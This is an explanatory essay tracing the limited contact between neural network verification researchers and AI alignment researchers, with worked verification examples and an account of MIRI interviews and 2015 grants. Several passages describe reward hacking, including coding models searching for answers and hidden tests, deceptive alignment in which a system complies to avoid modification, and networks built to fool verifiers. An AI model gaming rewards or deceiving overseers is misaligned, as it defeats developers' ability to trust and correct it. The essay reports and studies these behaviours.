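# Why neural network verification researchers and AI alignment researchers had little to do with each other

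## What each community studies and what counts as exchange between them

Researchers in neural network verification, a branch of computer science, take a trained neural network and a precisely stated property. They try either to prove that the network has the property for every input in a given set or to find an input for which it fails. AI alignment researchers study how to make capable AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Both fields deal with the safety of systems that learn their behaviour from data, but they seem to have shared rather little in the way of people, money or ideas before about 2023.

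The verification community consists of academic researchers, mostly from formal methods, control theory and machine learning. (Formal methods is the branch of computer science that specifies systems mathematically and proves that they meet the specification.) These researchers build programs called verifiers and have compared them in a public competition every year since 2020. Eleven teams entered the latest round, which ended in July 2026 at a symposium in Lisbon attached to a large formal methods conference (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The alignment community is more scattered, with members in AI companies, nonprofits and some university departments.

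### Proving a property of a network

Verification researchers treat a neural network as a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The inputs might be the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit, and the outputs ten scores, one for each possible digit. Layers of simple units compute the outputs from the inputs. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by constants called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so an engineer who reads them learns very little about what the network will do with an unfamiliar input.

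A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Nobody can write a full specification for most of the jobs that people give to neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that there is no mathematical definition of recognising a cat, which is why people use a network for the job. Verification researchers therefore settle for partial specifications, usually input-output properties, which state that if the input lies in set X, the output lies in set Y. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) organise their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, around properties of this form.

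The most studied property of this form is robustness. Take a picture that the network labels as a 7. Let X be all the pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Y be all the outputs in which 7 has the highest score. If a verifier proves that every picture in X gives an output in Y, then no change within that limit alters the network's answer, and researchers call this certified robustness. Other properties depend on what the network is used for. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network that must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing.

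Testing cannot prove such a property, because X contains far too many inputs to try. A very small network is enough to show what a verifier does instead. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

The method that requires the least computation pushes ranges of numbers through the network, one operation at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Adding the two upper ends gives y ≤ 3, which is correct but too loose to help, since 3 is more than 2.5. The two units cannot reach their maximums together, because x₁ − x₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and x₁ + x₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1. Albarghouthi explains that interval arithmetic's bounds are so often too loose because it keeps a range for each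 value but discards the relations between values.

Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ recovers what the intervals lost:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU passes its input through unchanged. Then y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU outputs zero. Then y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The other ReLU needs no split, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The two cases cover every allowed input, so y ≤ 2 everywhere, which proves y ≤ 2.5.

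The trick works because a ReLU network becomes a single linear formula once the verifier has fixed which units are on and which are off. In the first case, x₂ then cancels. Swisa and Katz (2025) explain in *Learning to Split* that a network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N on-off patterns, which is about a billion for 30 units. Practical verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and split only on the units whose sign those bounds leave unsettled. The order of the splits also matters a good deal. Swisa and Katz trained a learning agent to choose it and cut average verification time by 6 to 56 per cent, depending on the set of problems and the method they compared it with.

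A verifier can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. It is *sound* if it never reports that a false property holds, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Interval arithmetic is sound because its ranges always contain the true values, but it is incomplete. In the example, it returns "unknown" both for y ≤ 2.5, which is true, and for y ≤ 1.5, which is false because the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2. An input that breaks the property is called a counterexample. Splitting on enough ReLUs gives a verifier that is both sound and complete. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) starts from this fact.

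The competition's scoring shows how much the community cares about soundness. In 2026 a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, earned nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

Even a sound verifier proves something about a mathematical function that a computer only approximates, because computers round numbers. In single-precision arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular machine's precision or order of operations, and fooled every verifier they tested. It takes an attacker to produce a gap that bad, but the guarantee is still narrower than the word "proof" suggests. After seven competitions, Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

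### Getting a system to pursue the intended goal

In the worked example, the requirement that y stay below 2.5 was given. Alignment researchers worry about how to specify such a requirement, because it is hard to write down what one wants from a capable AI system at all.

Developers train many such systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward stands in for what the developers want, but it tends to leave things out. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) gives the familiar example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and the reward doesn't account for the vase. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls the problem of specifying a reward that faithfully reflects human values and intentions *outer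 alignment*.

A system can also score well without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, a boat in a computer game. The designers wanted the boat to finish a race quickly, but rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. As DeepMind (2020) explained, this changed the best strategy, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

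The problem persists in better models. Developers now train coding models by rewarding them when a program passes its tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models programming problems in an environment that did not leak the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them. The models looked in the project's history for the official fix, then in the raw files of the version-control system, then on the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. The results in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) look milder, with exploit rates ranging from zero for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two results may not conflict, since the attempts that Gui recorded clustered on the hardest problems.

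Even with a perfect reward, a system could learn the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates outer alignment from *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a system that has its own goals to adopt the goal in the reward. Suppose developers train agents to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. One agent might learn to go to doors and another to go to red things. Both would earn full reward in every training maze, and nobody could tell them apart until they faced a maze with a blue door and a red object somewhere else.

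In *deceptive alignment*, a system behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. According to Hubinger and colleagues, such a system has worked out which behavior training rewards, and complies so that training will not modify it.

### Two typical questions

Verification researchers typically ask whether a network's output stays within a given set, while alignment researchers typically ask what a system is trying to do.

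The two communities ask about different aspects of a network. Albarghouthi teaches students that correctness properties concern a network's inputs and outputs, not how it gets from one to the other. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with that internal process. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on some goal, so input-output behaviour alone cannot make a system an optimizer. The verification community's tools matched its focus on inputs and outputs. In early 2025, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the standard language for writing specifications could not express properties of a network's hidden units.

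Still, the two communities' questions overlap more than this suggests. In the maze example, a verifier could in principle check that the agent's every move leads towards the door, for all mazes in some set X. If X included mazes with blue doors and stray red objects, it would matter much less whether the agent had learned "door" or "red", because a proof would hold across X whatever the agent's goal. The obstacle is defining X and Y. For a toy network X is a square, but nobody has written down the set of situations that a general-purpose assistant may meet, or the set of acceptable actions in them.

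Several verification researchers, including Albarghouthi, argue that specification is harder than verification, and that the hard part is asking the right questions. Outer alignment is also a specification problem, so the two communities shared at least one large problem but described it in different terms.

The two communities also used the word "safety" for different things. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, groups its participants' meanings of the word into safety with respect to the system's state (a drone does not hit the ceiling), to adversaries, and to the people who deal with the system. It has no separate category for systems with the wrong goal. The closest it comes is a remark that a model should count as unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons.

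### Kinds of exchange and the records they leave

Two research communities can have to do with each other in several ways, and most of them leave a paper trail.

| Kind of exchange | Record it leaves | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Reference lists | Work that people read and never cite |
| Shared authors | Author lists and affiliations | Help that earned only a thank-you |
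| Hires | CVs, staff pages, changed affiliations | People who change topic and keep their job |
| Grants | Funders' databases, funding notes in papers | How far the money changed anyone's research |
| Shared meetings | Programmes, participant lists, workshop reports | Whether anybody kept in touch |

A citation in an introduction takes its author one line, while a joint paper or a new job takes months or years, so a handful of joint papers is stronger evidence of exchange than a long list of polite references. A citation index would also miss contact that appears only in acknowledgments and funding notes. On the first page of their paper, Hubinger and colleagues thank thirteen readers by name and report support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

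The same document can also be stronger evidence of exchange on one measure than on another. The *Science of Safe AI* workshop brought together researchers with grants from a programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research in this period. Most of the grant holders came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. The participant list includes three of the nine people who wrote the 2026 competition report, as well as the faculty adviser of the winning team. The grants clearly count as exchange. The meeting is weaker evidence, because the listed affiliations are universities, government agencies, IBM Research and the software firm Galois, and do not include any frontier AI laboratory or alignment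 nonprofit.

The claim that the two communities kept apart should be tested against records like these, and it may be only partly true. Low numbers alone will not establish it, because many specialities within computer science rarely cite one another and nobody thinks that needs explaining. Albarghouthi wrote in 2021 that there had been almost no bridges between verification and neural networks until very recently, so in 2013 there was hardly a neural network verification community for alignment researchers to have contact with. The claim is therefore interesting only for the years when both groups were active, and only if they had less contact than their common problem would suggest. A steady run of joint papers, hires or grants from those years would count heavily against it.

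## First contacts between AI risk researchers and formal methods experts, 2013–2015

Neural network verification barely existed in 2013, but formal methods was decades old. People who worried about advanced AI sought out formal methods experts, and over the next two years they interviewed at least nine and paid for a handful of projects that relied on proof. The two sides largely agreed that it is very hard to write down what an AI system should do. They disagreed about whether safety requires proof at all and whether to start from today's systems or from imagined future ones.

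### The case for proof, and its limits

In February 2013 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing that a system is safe. Engineers would first build formal models of the hardware and the programming environment, then use those models to prove that a program obeys certain constraints whenever it runs.

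The first constraints on Omohundro's list were modest and did not require anyone to define good behaviour in general. A system should run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably in specified conditions, and limit its self-improvement so that the other constraints continue to hold. Omohundro believed that systems with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire more resources, and these constraints would stop them from acting on that reason.

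Omohundro also saw how such a proof could fail. "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on," he wrote, and a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for situations that the model describes wrongly. Security researchers, for example, had recently extracted a secret key from one virtual machine by running another on the same computer and watching the part of the processor that both used, even though the two machines were supposed to be separate. Omohundro proposed giving a system goals that make it want to obey its constraints, and also proving from outside that it obeys them. The goals alone would not be enough, because the system would interpret them through its own picture of the world, which might differ from its designers'.

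Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the limits of proof that October in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Muehlhauser started from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin had proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number, and cryptographers had wanted "provably secure" systems ever since. Muehlhauser gave three reasons why the phrase misleads:

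1. The proof rests on an assumption. Rabin showed that anyone who could break the system efficiently could also factor efficiently, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard.
2. The formal requirements may leave out something that an attacker can do. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message would find Rabin's system much easier to break. Other attackers have worked out secrets from a computer's power consumption, which security proofs usually ignore.
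3. The proof may be wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later another group broke the scheme easily, because the proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

Muehlhauser applied the last two reasons to AI. Nobody can be certain that a formal specification of "friendliness" captures everything people care about, or that a long proof has no mistakes in it. He expected the specification to be much harder for friendliness than for security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. Although he headed an organisation that wanted proofs, he was the first in these exchanges to clearly state what became the standard objection to verifying advanced AI, that a proof covers only what the specification covers.

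MIRI wanted proofs anyway, partly because an AI might rewrite itself many times. "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work," Muehlhauser wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had argued in 2005 that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the logic is consistent, because the steps can't fail independently. With less rigorous checks, each rewrite adds a separate risk of failure. If an AI rewrites itself ten thousand times and each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that the goals survive is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

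Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI system. He thought that perhaps only the top layer, which makes the decisions, would need a design that allowed proofs. He took that idea from Michael Fisher, a formal methods researcher whom he interviewed the following spring.

### MIRI's interviews

MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) counts 54 expert interviews that year, on many subjects. Judging by the biographies MIRI published with its interviews, at least nine of the people it interviewed in 2013 and 2014 worked in formal methods.

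| Interviewee | Employer at the time | Line of work |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Constable | Cornell University | Automated reasoning and software verification |
| Kathleen Fisher | DARPA, a US military research agency | Ran a programme on high-assurance military software |
| Michael Fisher | University of Liverpool | Verification of autonomous systems |
| Gerwin Klein | NICTA, an Australian research centre | Led the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system |
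| Benjamin Pierce | University of Pennsylvania | Programming languages and secure computer design |
| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon University | Proofs about computers that control physical machines |
| Armando Tacchella | University of Genoa | Verification of neural networks and control systems |
| Aaron Tomb | Galois, a software firm | Crowd-sourced software verification |
| Emil Vassev | Lero, an Irish software research centre | Formal specification of self-adapting systems |

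MIRI also interviewed Josef Urban, who applied AI methods to large libraries of formal mathematics. Some of these conversations had little to do with advanced AI. Pierce talked about rebuilding computer security from scratch, in MIRI's *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014), and Tomb explained how his firm was crowd-sourcing software verification for DARPA, as Galois' *Crowd-sourcing Software Verification* (2014) reported. (Kathleen Fisher took a post many years later at the British research agency ARIA, which funds work on AI safety.)

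In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Muehlhauser told Vassev that AI scientists seemed to belong to at least two "cultures" of system safety. People in the first build a system that works and try to make it safe near the end, while people in the second think strong guarantees are generally possible only if engineers design for safety from the start. He placed most of the machine learning researchers he had spoken to in the first culture, and Kathleen Fisher and others who worked on safety-critical systems in the second. Vassev saw a place for both but leaned towards the second.

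In Muehlhauser's account, MIRI and the formal methods experts were on one side and machine learning was on the other. The later split between verification and alignment did not follow that division.

Vassev thought engineers could formalise more or less anything they could measure or express as a function, but not ethics, feelings or cultural differences. Muehlhauser gave the example of a self-driving car that must never injure a pedestrian. He presumed that nobody was close to formalising that requirement, and asked what engineers could prove instead. Vassev suggested listing the dangerous situations and writing a rule for each. For example, the car would slow to 20 miles an hour near a school, and turn off its engine if the brakes failed near pedestrians. Engineers could check rules like these, but a car that obeyed them all could still hit someone in a situation nobody had listed. Vassev's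 intuition was that good use of formal methods could bring a system "up to 99%" safety, though he gave no calculation.

Michael Fisher came closest to the question that alignment researchers ask. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), he said he wanted to verify a robot's beliefs and intentions as well as its actions. One might, for example, prove that when someone makes a request, there is at least an 80 per cent probability that the robot believes the request was made and then intends to reply within 30 seconds. This makes sense in his designs because a small top-level program stores beliefs and intentions as explicit logical rules, while other modules handle the low-level work. Fisher meant to keep that program as small as possible because proofs get much harder as the number of rules grows, even though the rules stay readable. A trained neural network has no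 such list of intentions for a verifier to read, so his method does not apply to systems that learn their goals.

Klein also preferred small systems designed with proof in mind. He told MIRI that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, against a few million for Linux, and that his team designed it so that they could verify it. He thought it was possible to verify a program that wasn't designed for verification, but that doing so cost far more and came too late to fix serious problems. For autonomous vehicles, he recommended pairing a complex controller with a simple verified one that takes over if anything goes wrong and, for example, lands the aircraft. By definition, nobody can prove that a system is safe if its behaviour is truly unexpected, and Klein thought we would have to deal with such systems more as we deal with people.

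### An early meeting with neural network verification

Of the people on the list, Tacchella matters most to the later history because he had already verified neural networks. In MIRI's interview *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014), Muehlhauser asked him about a 2009 paper he wrote with Luca Pulina, so at least one person at MIRI knew of the field when it consisted of a few papers.

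Pulina and Tacchella's networks used smooth functions such as the logistic function instead of ReLUs, and no algorithm can settle every question in a logic that includes such functions. They therefore bounded the network with intervals and used an automatic solver to check whether the bounds could leave a permitted range. If the bounds stayed inside, this proved that the network's output did too. If not, they ran the real network on inputs from the interval that had caused the problem. If its output also left the range, the network needed fixing. Otherwise the alarm was false, and they made the intervals finer and repeated the check. In principle this can go on forever, but Tacchella reported that a reasonable number of rounds was often enough.

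Muehlhauser asked whether this made the network more transparent. Tacchella said it did not show which rule each neuron implemented. It showed the user where the network's behaviour broke the specification, which helps with repairs. So the difference between checking a network's outputs and understanding its internal workings was already clear in March 2014.

Muehlhauser then described two approaches to long-term AI safety. Researchers can extend methods that work on today's limited systems, or imagine the systems of several decades from now and use that to guide current work. He gave three examples of the second approach, including work on how a self-modifying agent could reason about changes to its own code. Tacchella had not heard of any of them. He found them "visionary" and thought such speculation was useful preparation, but said that as an engineer he preferred to be pragmatic. Autonomous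 cars were already on the road, and he wanted research that would make them trustworthy within a few years.

He doubted that anyone would release strongly autonomous robots without convincing evidence that they were harmless. He did not think verification before release could provide all of that evidence, so he expected to also need simple monitors that check safety conditions while the robot runs.

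These contacts were limited. Muehlhauser read the experts' papers closely and quoted from them to the experts, but they did not have to read MIRI's papers in return. Platzer later won a grant from an AI risk nonprofit, which is the clearest sign that any of the nine kept up the connection.

### Steinhardt's diagnosis

Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, had views on why more researchers did not engage with MIRI. In October 2013 he joined a meeting about MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell called the meeting because, he said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei often thought the strategy was bad. Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again on 21 January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased summary of their conversation.

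Steinhardt said that program analysis researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets formal requirements, but that it was much harder to find formal requirements that match what people intuitively want. These researchers would be delighted to see progress on the harder problem, he said, but few worked on it because everyone knew it was very hard and nobody saw a good way in. He suggested that a measure of progress would attract them, since people tend to work on what they can evaluate. Neural network verification researchers eventually got a measure of progress in their annual competition, but it rewards proofs of specifications that somebody else has supplied.

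The two men disagreed about what kept researchers away. Muehlhauser blamed a lack of background knowledge. AI researchers would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years off and then, when he pressed them, admit that they had never thought about the evidence. Steinhardt thought that cultural distance and poor communication were bigger problems. MIRI's website opened with claims that he rejected, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. He cared about AI safety without believing these claims, and he thought other researchers could too. He thought MIRI should talk about the harm that badly engineered autonomous systems can do, and then point to a well-defined next problem.

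Muehlhauser had drafted a pitch like that, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked it because they expected it to attract work of very little value. He partly sympathized because he had seen at MIRI's workshops that researchers who treated the problems as interesting logic puzzles could work all day on something close to the subject and contribute nothing useful.

Tacchella's interview, six weeks later, fits both explanations. He did not know MIRI's literature, as Muehlhauser would have predicted. But after hearing about it, he still preferred problems he could work on with current technology, and more background reading might not have changed that.

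A disagreement about method underlay the question of communication. Steinhardt wanted to place problems on a sliding scale, from today's systems to those a few decades away, and solve the easier ones first. Muehlhauser answered that a self-improving general AI is a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because researchers cannot test the AI, turn it off, adjust it and test it again. Steinhardt also said he did not consider it a "slam-dunk" that we need to prove systems safe. Muehlhauser retreated to a weaker claim, that proving some properties of a system's core would give more assurance than testing alone, which he said was just the normal argument for verifying safety-critical software.

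Muehlhauser and Steinhardt were closer on what to do next. Muehlhauser was fairly optimistic that a verified core, perhaps a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4, could one day make an AI's decisions while unverified modules handled vision and movement. Steinhardt's first suggestion for new researchers was to turn intuitively desirable constraints into formal specifications, and his second was to make verification more flexible, for instance by mixing logic with probability.

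In an August 2014 essay, MIRI divided research on general AI into work to develop tools for verifying that a system meets its specification, and work to determine what we want from such a system, its requirements, and to build toy models of it. MIRI chose to concentrate on requirements because it expected to learn more about the whole problem that way, and because the area was much less crowded, with no established venues, supervisors or peers. This was a sensible division of labour for a small organisation, but it left MIRI's researchers with few reasons to collaborate with verification researchers. The requirements MIRI studied, such as how an agent should reason about copies of itself that it has modified, were also far from anything verification researchers could use.

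The same essay contains an early version of the worry about deceptive alignment. MIRI thought that engineers who relied only on categories from ordinary software might overlook a system that made itself look safe in order to pass inspection.

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser discussed verification again on 19 August 2015. By then Muehlhauser was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and Steinhardt, who later worked on certified robustness, was advising it. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), he said computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level requirements, or "contracts", such as that a program never reads information defined as out of bounds, or that a number stays within a range. Neural network verifiers prove properties of the second kind.

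Attackers could already get around even these simple contracts by measuring things that the formal description leaves out. Steinhardt expected the problem to grow as systems dealt more with the real world, because it would be harder to specify what matters. Much as he had nineteen months earlier, he thought that too few people were studying how to state complex real-world contracts, and that more would do so if they had better tools.

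### Verification among the 2015 research priorities

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave verification a more prominent place. In January 2015 it issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, which over 8,000 people eventually signed. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the programme behind the letter. They sorted the computer science into four headings, which they used for both short-term and long-term problems:

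- Verification asks whether we built the system right, meaning whether it satisfies its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether we built the right system, since one that meets its requirements may still do things that nobody wants.
- Security is about stopping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running.

Most of what alignment researchers study falls under validity and control. The long-term problems in these two areas include learning human values and building systems that do not resist being switched off.

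Russell and colleagues explained the gap between verification and validity using the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with such a proof can still fail its users because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what they wanted. Their example of a bad ψ resembles the boat that kept hitting the same blocks. A robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible will repeatedly dump its dirt and clean it up again, and a proof that it satisfies ψ would be correct.

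No second proof can close this gap, because proving that satisfying ψ leads to beneficial behaviour would require a formal definition of "beneficial", and there isn't one. Muehlhauser had made the same point in 2013, but he argued from uncertainty, saying that we can never be sure the specification is complete, whereas Russell and colleagues argued from logic.

The long-term part of the verification section dealt with systems that modify themselves. Such an agent might change itself only if it can prove that the modified version will act safely. The modified version will act on its own proofs, so the agent has to trust those proofs. In the obvious approach, the agent would need to prove that its own proof system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any sufficiently strong, consistent system. MIRI had been working on this obstacle. It has little to do with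 the practical difficulty that researchers verifying neural networks faced, which was the amount of computation required.

The verification pages cite work by five of MIRI's interviewees: Klein, Platzer, Tacchella and both Fishers. Muehlhauser gave feedback on the draft, so his interviews may have influenced the choice of references, though anyone surveying the field would have found some of these names. The pages cover neural network verification in half a sentence, with three references.

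### The 2015 grants

Funding followed in July, when the Future of Life Institute announced 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The teams would share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, including $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The institute's later record, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists the total as $6.5 million.

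Four of the projects had formal proof or formal guarantees at their centre:

- Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 for "Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*. He proposed to program several standard algorithms that update beliefs in the light of evidence, and to prove that each program obeys the laws of probability.
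- André Platzer proposed to extend KeYmaera, his tool for verifying computers that control physical machines, to machines that use AI. He had already applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with considerable effort, and wanted to reduce that effort.
- Stefano Ermon planned methods of reasoning about probabilities that come with certificates of their accuracy, as in formal verification.
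- Ramana Kumar planned to build toy agents that reason about their own modifications, using proposed ways around the Gödel obstacle, and hoped to interest people who build theorem-proving software.

Open Philanthropy later noted that many of the projects in the round lasted three years and had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year. If the projects of Platzer, Ermon and Kumar cost that much, all four together received roughly a tenth of the money. By comparison, the institute recommended $1.5 million for a single policy research centre at Oxford.

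None of the four proposed to prove a property of a trained neural network. Aiken wanted to verify the code of reasoning algorithms that people had designed, an ordinary software verification problem with some hard mathematics added. Fuxin Li's project was probably the closest to neural network verification. Li noted that changes to an image too small for people to see could increase a network's error rate, and he proposed to estimate how far to trust each prediction.

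One winning team, from the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, rejected proof outright. It argued that proofs about self-improving systems rest on idealised assumptions, run into the same logical obstacles that interested Kumar, and require either great foresight or a hopeless search for provably beneficial changes. The team wanted to let a system make small, reversible changes and keep the ones that experience supported. The funding institute was therefore paying for both work on the Gödel obstacle and an attempt to avoid it.

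It is hard to say what the verification projects achieved. A year and a half into the round, Open Philanthropy reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops organised or attended by grantees, but those totals cover all the projects, not just the ones on verification. The institute's page on Aiken's project describes the plan but lists no papers. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers might relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. It did not name any projects, and Platzer's open plan to extend his own tool is normal in academic research. The budgets may have mattered more, since $60,000 a year was less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

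## Two different problem statements, 2016–2018

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper listing five problems in AI safety, in which proofs about neural networks played almost no part. In February 2017, five researchers at Stanford published a paper that proved properties of trained neural networks, something none of the 2015 verification grants had attempted. The networks were designed to stop drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each paper gave newcomers to its field something specific to work on.

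The problems were different because the groups took different things as given. The Stanford verification researchers had a requirement and wanted a faster way to check it, while the alignment researchers had a capable learner and wanted a way to tell it what to do. Distance doesn't explain the difference, since Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the list, was also at Stanford. Another co-author, Paul Christiano, was at Berkeley, where Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry were working out what formal methods would need to deal with AI.

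### How Reluplex works

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to postpone most of the case splits that a complete verifier of ReLU networks would otherwise need.

They started from the simplex method, a standard technique for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable between a lower and an upper limit. In their version, every variable starts at zero, which satisfies the equations but may break some limits. The method then brings one variable at a time back within its limits, adjusting others so the equations still hold. If a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction needed, the problem has no solution.

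Simplex cannot represent a ReLU, because a ReLU is not linear. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Linear equations connect these variables to the neighbouring layers, but the output must also equal max(0, input). Reluplex lets the search violate this condition temporarily and repair it later, just as simplex does with the limits on variables.

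Their small example is a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and y is the sum of the two units' outputs. The question is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. This puts y below its lower limit, so the algorithm raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y must equal the sum of the two units' outputs, the algorithm raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
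3. The first unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU. The algorithm raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The second unit's input must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is still 0, which is correct for a negative input.

Everything is now consistent, and the answer is yes, because x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5. The algorithm never had to consider separately whether each unit was on or off. To prove a safety property, the user asks in the same way whether any input violates it. Any solution Reluplex finds is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds.

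Repairs can also repeat endlessly, because fixing one unit may break another. Reluplex counts the repairs to each unit and splits on a unit only when its count reaches five. Each split also narrows the limits on other variables, sometimes enough to show that another unit must be on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units narrowed the limits enough to settle all the rest. When the algorithm reaches a contradiction, it also looks for the split that caused it. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three at once.

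The program used ordinary rounded arithmetic, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error was too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Szász and colleagues later exploited the same kind of weakness in other verifiers.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

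Katz and colleagues also showed that this kind of verification is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can compute "not A" as 1 − A, and it can compute a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

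1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network's output is the sum of the clause values, so with n clauses it reaches n only if all of them are true. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof has to restrict them to exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added extra units to do this, but those units still allow an input of 0.5. One fix is to require that x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals 0, which is true only when x is 0 or 1. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a repaired proof in 2021, so the theorem still holds.

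NP-completeness did not discourage verification researchers much. It concerns the worst case, and people who build solvers for logic puzzles were used to such problems often being manageable in practice. NP-completeness also made progress easy to recognise, because a better verifier handles larger networks or takes less time.

### A specification from aviation

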